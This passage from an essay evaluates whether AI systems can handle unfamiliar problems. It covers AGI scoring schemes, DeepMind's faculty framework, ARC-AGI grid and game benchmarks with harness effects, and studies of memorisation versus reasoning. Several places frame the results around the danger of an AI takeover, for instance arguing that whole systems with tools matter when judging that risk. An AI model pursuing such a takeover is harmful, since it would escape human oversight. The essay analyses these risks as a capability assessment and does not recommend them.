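Most of the total score reflects breadth of existing ability. The part that deals most directly with unfamiliar problems is on-the-spot reasoning, which covers problems that people can't solve by habit alone. GPT-5 earned full marks there for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, but only half marks for discovering a rule from examples. It earned nothing for adaptation, which is worth one point. One test of adaptation is a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer the rule from being right or wrong. Storing new memories also matters for learning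 an unfamiliar job, but a machine could score 80 per cent with zero for both on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored seven points about two years later, which is a reason not to treat GPT-4's failure as permanent.

### The trouble with averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the others. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this, writing that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

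Fourati would replace the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the separate abilities, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. Suppose one system scores 50 on each of two abilities, and another scores 90 and 10. The first gets 50 whatever p is, while the second gets 50 when p is 1, 30 when p is 0 and 18 when p is −1.

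Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score falls from 58 per cent, Fourati's figure for the ordinary average, to 24 per cent. That ordinary average is now given as 57 per cent. GPT-4's score falls from 27 per cent to 7 per cent.

The objection is sound, but the figure of 24 per cent is less reliable. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Replacing it with 1 per cent instead gives about 39. No test can distinguish between those two levels of memory, yet the choice more than doubles the result. Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on a version of Chollet's puzzles, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests aren't necessarily comparable.

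Newer models also have uneven abilities. Some that do breakthrough-level work in mathematics still miscount objects in a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across a family of four related questions, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Much of that fall is to be expected, since a system that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent questions right only about 89 per cent of the time. The type of mistake is more telling, as 73 per cent of all the wrong answers involved visual perception.

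### Comparing machines with a sample of people

Nineteen years after proposing the universal formula, Legg helped to write a much more practical one-species alternative. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a framework from Google DeepMind that compares AI systems with people on ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
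- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching approach

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. The procedure has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, so that the system can't have met the answers in training, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results.
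2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in any of ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, and that one above the median in all ten would probably do well at many. Few people would meet this second standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true proportion is higher, but it is probably still well below half.

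The published profiles describe imaginary systems because good tests didn't yet exist for several of the faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest evaluation gaps, including learning. This matters for step 2 because handling unfamiliar problems depends most on learning.

Private tasks help, but a new question is not necessarily an unfamiliar problem. A child who has learned long division can solve a division problem that nobody has set before. The framework therefore measures the handling of unfamiliar problems only where its tests of learning, problem solving and flexible thinking require people and machines to find a new method. Elsewhere it measures breadth, although more fairly than a test with no human sample for comparison.

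Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, not just the model. They admit the odd consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when engineers improve its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. But the whole system is the right thing to test when judging the danger of a takeover, because if a harness supplies the memory that GPT-5 lacked, it hardly matters that the model alone would have forgotten.

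### Strange intelligence

One system can meet some of these definitions and fail others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on psychological testing or learning efficiency. More evidence may not end such a dispute, because the two sides are measuring different things.

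In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any single scale could measure general intelligence. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight them. For any scheme that gives a system one score, another equally plausible scheme would give a very different score.

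The measures above support them. Legg and Hutter have to choose a programming language, Chollet leaves the value of each task to the tester, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would have been reasonable. Burnell and colleagues partly avoid the problem by reporting ten results without a total, but they still have to combine results from many tasks into one score for each faculty.

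Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. Machines differ from brains in structure and origin, so even when they reach the same answers as people, we should expect them to make different mistakes.

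So a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program that labelled the original correctly will mislabel the altered version. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. They add that optical illusions fool people just as absurdly, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

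They are equally sceptical about high scores. Language models already do better than the average person on IQ tests. In people, a high score may be a sign of wider ability, because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. That link may not hold in a machine that works differently. A calculator's speed at arithmetic, for example, is no sign that it can plan a journey.

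Still, if a system failed at nearly all the unfamiliar problems that people gave it, that would be good evidence that it couldn't handle them. A strange mistake can also matter a great deal in practice, as when a driverless car fails to recognise a pedestrian, even if the mistake is comparable to a human falling for an optical illusion. But a mistake like the miscounted mug isn't enough to support step 2, nor is an IQ score enough to show that AGI has arrived.

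Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people may be caught off guard if they expect AI to become like us before it surpasses us. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. One of their examples is a system that can plan and carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids. Such a system could be very dangerous even if it couldn't remember a short list of items.

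## How well does AI handle puzzles and games it has never seen?

A direct way to test whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems is to invent new ones and keep them secret. Chollet has done this since 2019 with a series of tests called ARC-AGI, named after his first collection of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop, now builds the tests and publishes the scores. Versions 1 and 2 use coloured grids. Version 3, which came out in March 2026, uses small video games without instructions. By November 2026 the best AI models had scored above 95 per cent on all three.

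### Coloured grids

Each grid puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the left-hand grid of every pair into the right-hand one, then apply it to a new grid. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

Suppose the left-hand grids contain blue loops on a black background, and the right-hand grids are the same except that the inside of each loop is yellow. The new grid has three loops, one of them with a gap. Someone who takes the rule to be "fill whatever is enclosed" will fill two loops and leave the broken one alone, while someone who takes it to be "paint the black cells next to blue ones" will get it wrong.

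The only prior knowledge the puzzle requires is a sense of inside and outside, which Chollet treats as inborn. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help, and three or four examples are too few for a program that learns from thousands.

Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required longer chains of reasoning. A puzzle might add a small coloured mark in the corner that sets the colour of the filling, so the solver also has to realise that the mark is a symbol. The foundation's paper on version 3, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest, people with no training can solve every puzzle in version 2.

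Computers made slow progress on version 1 for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did worse, rising from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a post by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

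Version 2 did not last as long. The best contest entry solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles in 2025 and 91.25 per cent in 2026. These entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they are much smaller than the leading commercial models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the commercial models' scores reached 92.5 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8 per cent with GPT-6.2 in November.

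ARC Prize suspects that developers' training data came to include large numbers of similar puzzles, which would make the later puzzles less unfamiliar than they look. This was one reason it made version 3 very different.

### Games without instructions

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes are objects or what counts as winning. At launch, the standard prompt told a model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and how to submit a move.

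A player therefore has to experiment. Pressing a key may move a square, and moving the square onto another shape may change its colour. The player has to work out the rules from these changes, guess what the game rewards and plan how to get there. The first level is easy, and players sometimes win it by luck. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. One game, known only by the code tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, so the player has to do more than find the way through. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

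The designers worked to keep the games unfamiliar. They avoided resemblances to existing video games and left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. To rule out luck, they accepted a level only if random play would win it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

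The 135 games form three sets:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play and study.
- 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak.
- 55 fully private games, which it uses to judge its contest.

The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. High scores on the public games mean little by themselves, because a developer can tailor a system to games that everyone can see. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

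### How people did

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. For the human figure, nearly 500 members of the public played candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. They received between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried a typical game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level, so the 100% doesn't mean that everyone finished every game.

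ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each of the 25 public games. Added together, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of twelve finished sp80. In ka59, three of ten players completed all seven levels and three others completed none.

Some of the people who failed might have succeeded with more patience. Testers asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes, but the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so many gave up early. Even so, these results support only the modest form of the argument's first step. Some people can solve almost any of these games without preparation, but many others tested alongside them cannot or do not.

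### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many moves a player needs as well as on whether the player wins. For each level, the formula in the foundation's paper is:

S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took, and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. The "min" caps the ratio at 1.15, so an AI that finds a rare shortcut can't earn a very high score for it.

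Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the AI takes 25. The ratio is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8, and squaring it gives a score of 0.64, or 64 per cent. If the AI takes 40 actions, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 25 per cent. At 100 actions the score would be 4 per cent, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point to save money. An unfinished level scores zero. Only actions in the game count, so the time a model spends thinking before each one doesn't affect its score.

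Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total, the second 2/15 and so on, up to 5/15 for the last. An AI that scored 100, 64 and 25 per cent on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 × 100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 25) ÷ 15, or about 20 per cent. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 40 per cent. The overall score is the average across all games.

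Under these strict rules, a system that finished every level of every game but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25 per cent. The baseline also excludes everyone who failed the level, so on the hardest levels it reflects the few players who succeeded, not the typical tester. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

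When ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, the four leading models it tested scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent on the semi-private set. A much simpler program had scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games in a trial contest the previous summer. The program used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those. The games were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but language models evidently had no advantage.

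The table gives some of the highest semi-private scores since then. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In September, ARC Prize began to report scores from the provider's harness, which it calls the Provider Adapter. This harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | – |
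| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7 per cent, an eightfold increase in eight weeks. The most widely repeated comparison gives Astra 99.9 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this score and Sol's 7.8 came from different harnesses.

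The standard test also changed slightly. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5 per cent, the foundation rewrote its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. It did not retest six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the improvement since March may therefore come from the better prompt, but the new wording is unlikely to account for a rise from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent.

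Most other models did far worse. ARC Prize lists 10.05 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 in September and 5.81 per cent for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on the version 2 grids but only 2.55 per cent on the games. A model can evidently do well on static puzzles and still do badly on games that it has to explore.

Contest entries are a separate category because people build them specifically for these games and run them offline under tight computing limits. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner on ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent, and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The score is impressive for a small system, but it is weaker evidence of general intelligence than a similar score from a model nobody had prepared for the task. Some of the ingenuity belongs to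 the entry's designers, much as Roitblat would say.

### Why memory made such a difference

Sol's score of 7.8 per cent puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had already examined why two other models failed, and OpenAI studied Sol's attempts in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the findings.

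A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before it replies, and the standard harness deleted this reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the theories and plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again on each move.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 pictures. People need about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of the game vc33, so a model that played equally well would have lost the record of the level's start before finishing it.

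OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long, instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with a test on which its model looked bad, but ARC Prize's own trials of Astra bear it out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These are four of them:

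| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the provider's harness at the lowest reasoning setting than with the standard harness at the highest. Being able to build on earlier work mattered more than thinking hard about each move. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) with the provider's harness and took less than a third of the time.

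The harness removed an obstacle, but Astra was also much better at the games than Sol, so TNW's headline that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model" goes too far. OpenAI's experiment also preserved Sol's reasoning, yet Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra reached 99.9 per cent on the harder hidden ones.

Whether the higher figure is the fair one depends on what kind of help the harness gives. In its paper, the foundation rejected harnesses designed around particular games, with good evidence. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of the game tr87, but left it at 0 on bp35. The provider's harness contains no game-specific hints. It gives a model the memory that customers get in OpenAI's ordinary products, and human testers could remember their own reasoning too.

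ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, which provides all the information needed to win. That is a reasonable requirement for AGI, though no model has yet met it perfectly, and the best score is Fable 5.2's 81.2 per cent. But somebody worried about a takeover would want to know what the whole system can do. By that standard, poor memory in these games was mostly an engineering limit, since existing software removed it.

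### Turning a game into symbols

In its notes, Astra wrote down the objects, their positions and the rules that connected them, rather than keeping a picture of the screen with its thousands of cells. It used a compact notation that it made up for the game it was playing.

The game s5i5, for example, has coloured parts that grow and shrink. One of Astra's plans for it, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists three changes in the order to make them, with 8 and 10 standing for two colours. Another note lists the cell to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the control that turns a part. In wa30, where the player carries things around, Astra recorded "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning its character was at that position with nothing in its hands.

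Such notes take up much less space than a series of pictures. They also let a model predict the result of a sequence of moves before making any, which saves moves when its rules are right. If a prediction fails, one of its rules is wrong, and the model can correct it.

Other systems had already used this approach. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, described a harness that made existing models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. They reported a score of about 99 per cent on the public games. To get it, they reran any game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result. Their harness told the models to work this way, but Claude Opus 5 began to do something similar during the foundation's own tests that month. It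 put games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In the maze game tu93, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat, another for the moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Human testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad, so the results can't be used to compare Astra with people. They do illustrate how Astra can build an explanation of an unfamiliar system piece by piece.

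This is somewhat relevant to Roitblat's claim that machines can't solve insight problems, which call for a new representation. Nobody told Astra how to represent s5i5, and the representation it devised helped it win. However, its notation borrows heavily from algebra and programming, which people invented, and the designers made sure every game followed rules simple enough for a person to discover in a few minutes. Finding a good description of such a game is a smaller achievement than finding one for a problem nobody has been able to solve, but AI couldn't do it if step 2 were true as worded.

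### The difference that didn't last

ARC Prize had expected that even when an AI managed to win a game, it would still need far more moves to explore it than a person would. This was a natural expectation in 2025, when the best entries in the trial contest relied on trying as many actions as possible.

Astra, by contrast, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average, when run with the provider's harness and maximum effort. At that average, it would finish a level that takes a typical successful player 20 actions in about 10. ARC Prize writes that brute-force search programs are still wasteful, but the leading models tend either to get stuck or to play about as economically as people once they have worked out how a game works.

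This finding covers only experience inside the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts the knowledge a system starts with, and Astra had learned from far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. The score also excludes the cost of thinking. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. By cost, people were far more efficient, even allowing for the many failed attempts.

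The number of moves an AI needs may matter more to the question of takeover than what it costs to run, because a slow learner's failures would give people warning. In these games, Astra usually needed fewer moves than a typical successful player.

### How far the games resemble the world

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it warned at launch that a full score would not prove AGI. The games are deterministic (the same move in the same situation always has the same result) and closed-ended (the rules and the way to win are fixed), so a player can rely on a careful observation for the rest of the game.

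Real life is rarely as orderly as ARC-AGI-3, where nothing happens until the player acts and a player who does badly on a level can restart it. A company that cuts its prices may gain customers one year and start a ruinous price war the next, because its competitors have changed their minds.

The goals are also artificial, because a designer sets them beforehand. The player has to work out what counts as winning, so these games are less well structured than chess, which has published rules. But the game moves to the next level as soon as the player reaches the goal. Someone deciding what to do about a failing school gets no such signal and may spend years on the wrong goal without finding out. The foundation is planning a fourth version that will require new ideas as well as new solutions.

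These differences limit what the results can support, but they aren't enough to defend step 2 in its general form. People designed 55 games to be unlike anything the models had seen, kept them hidden and didn't explain them to the models. By November, several models were completing nearly all of them in about as few moves as people need. Anyone who still holds that AI cannot handle unfamiliar problems has to say which ones, or argue that the games were more familiar to the models than their designers believed.

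## Do AI systems solve new problems or recall old ones?

An AI system may do well on a test of unfamiliar problems because its training data contained very similar ones. In that case, it would have recalled an answer or a method, and step 2 of the argument could still be true despite the high score.

Roitblat says that inferring general intelligence from a high test score commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who has memorised the answer key gets the same mark as someone who knows the subject.

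Roitblat describes how a model could score well on Chollet's grid puzzles even though people had done all the abstract thinking. Developers could generate huge numbers of grids, pay people to label each one with the rule it illustrates, and train a model to report the labels. He doesn't claim that anyone has done this, only that you couldn't tell from the score whether they had.

The method a system uses to solve a problem determines what else it can do. For example, a checkerboard has 32 red and 32 black squares. If two red squares at opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the rest? A computer could try every arrangement, but it would have to start again for a larger board. Someone who notices that every domino covers one red and one black square can see that the dominoes can't cover the board, because 30 red squares and 32 black ones remain. The same reasoning works on the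 larger board. Both methods give the right answer for the original board, so that answer alone can't show which one a system used, but testing it on a series of larger boards could.

Roitblat's point therefore has limits. Affirming the consequent can't prove a conclusion, but a result can still be evidence for it. An empty cookie jar doesn't identify the thief, but crumbs on one child's shirt make that child a more likely suspect. Roitblat calls for carefully constructed experiments to find out whether an ability is general, so he seems to accept that a system's behavior can count as evidence if the test is good enough.

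### The same doubt about people

A student can also pass an exam by memorising past papers. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice adds 115 points to a score on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Practice is unlikely to make anyone that much more intelligent.

He thinks intelligence tests still have some use with people, because testers can assume that a person has human intelligence and ask only how much. A child's vocabulary may be a clue to how intelligent the child is, but a model's designers decide its vocabulary, so its size is not evidence of the model's intelligence.

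A language model has had far more practice material than any student, so the same test score is weaker evidence of ability. We can trust human scores partly because people forget things and don't have time to study every mathematics question on the web. The difference is one of degree, though, and the remedy for both is to ask questions that memorised answers won't fit.

### Changing the question

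Researchers have several ways to test whether a model is solving a problem or recalling an answer. They can alter a well-known problem so that the memorized answer is wrong, or keep a test secret. They can also read the reasoning the model writes or examine its network. None of these methods is foolproof. An altered problem may be harder for some other reason, a secret test may resemble a public one, and a model's written reasoning may not match its final answer.

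In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, took 100 word problems from a popular test of primary-school arithmetic and changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Most models did slightly worse on the new versions, although these required the same reasoning.

The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, lost about 17 percentage points.

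A system that only looked up answers would have failed nearly all the altered problems, so the models had learned methods that worked with other numbers. But they also seem to have relied on habits, such as using every number in the question, as schoolchildren often do.

### Apple's puzzles

Some of the same researchers later tried puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four of them:

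- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg to help. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc can never sit on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
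- In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

A program checked every move, and a single illegal one meant failure. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. The models also wrote less reasoning as they neared this point, though they had plenty of room for more. In two of the puzzles, the researchers gave the models a procedure for solving the problem, but it made little difference.

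The best evidence that the models relied on recall is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so these may rarely have appeared in the models' training data.

Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short, and that they did very well when he asked for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

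The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant his reply as a joke and that it contains many mistakes. But he was right about the impossible crossings, and the revised version of Apple's paper leaves them out, along with towers of more than 12 discs. His other objection is weaker, because by his own calculation the models had room to write out solutions for at least 12 discs, yet they failed well before that. The program is also poor evidence of reasoning, because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues note.

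Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so length was no longer an obstacle, but the model still struggled at around eight discs. It did much better at river crossings that had a solution. It could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Few web pages are likely to contain a solution for 100 pairs, so the model was probably extending a pattern rather than recalling a stored solution.

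### How small errors add up

*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticises Apple's researchers for overlooking mundane explanations. One is that a small chance of error on each move is enough to produce a collapse. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each move right, independent of the other moves, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of moves.

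| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This imaginary model is equally good at every size of puzzle, but it seems to lose the ability to reason at about eight discs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test of this idea in which language models had to give the opening moves for ten discs. The discs had random labels, so a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, in the way expected if errors accumulate.

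The explanation also undermines a more recent argument. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sudden drops in accuracy. They expected real reasoning to decline gradually, so they took the drops as a sign that models rely on brittle rules of thumb. But they also give the formula used in the table above and say that it leads to "sharp collapse". We therefore can't infer from a sudden drop whether a system is reasoning or relying on brittle rules of thumb.

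If accumulated errors are the problem, dividing the work and checking it should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. It treated each move as a separate task and completed more than a million moves without a mistake.

Checker Jumping was harder. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that GPT-5.2 made almost no mistakes on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few difficult ones. Taking a vote among repeated attempts didn't help on those moves, because most attempts made the same mistake. Instead, they had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its attempts disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved the puzzle with 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent of runs. In Apple's study, the models' accuracy had collapsed at about four pieces a side, or 24 moves.

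GPT-5.2 had a lot of help, since Pushkin and Abbé supplied the winning strategy and wrote the software that divided up the task. Apple's researchers had also supplied a procedure for this puzzle, but it was only to try possible moves and back out of dead ends. That was hardly a plan, so its failure to help is weak evidence that models can't follow one. The recursive method they gave for the Tower of Hanoi was a proper solution, so the models' failure to benefit from it is stronger evidence.

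Even so, much of the trouble with long puzzles came from engineering limits, since better software removed it. People also make mistakes on these puzzles, and we don't usually conclude that they can't reason. Gary Marcus sides with Apple's researchers in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but he grants that many people go wrong on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs.

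### Secret tests in a familiar format

Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still be trained on similar questions. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and three colleagues conclude that the leading models' reasoning depended on how well their training data covered the subject.

The foundation's most striking evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model each grid as numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. It had almost certainly learned the code from ARC puzzles in its training data.

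Chollet and colleagues call the effect of such practice "knowledge overfitting". They couldn't tell whether developers had caused it deliberately or how much it had raised the scores.

Knowing the colour code doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. Their report also describes a small program, CompressARC, that starts each puzzle with random parameters and learns only from that puzzle, so it has no earlier puzzles to recall. It solved 20 per cent of the version 1 evaluation puzzles but only 4 per cent of those in version 2. Some of the puzzles evidently don't require stored knowledge beyond what the designers built into the program, although its low scores suggest that additional knowledge helps a great deal.

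The report contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not bound to knowledge in the same way. People do rely on knowledge. A plumber, for example, will usually diagnose a faulty boiler faster than a lawyer. But people needed no practice to solve the version 2 puzzles.

### What 160 recordings revealed

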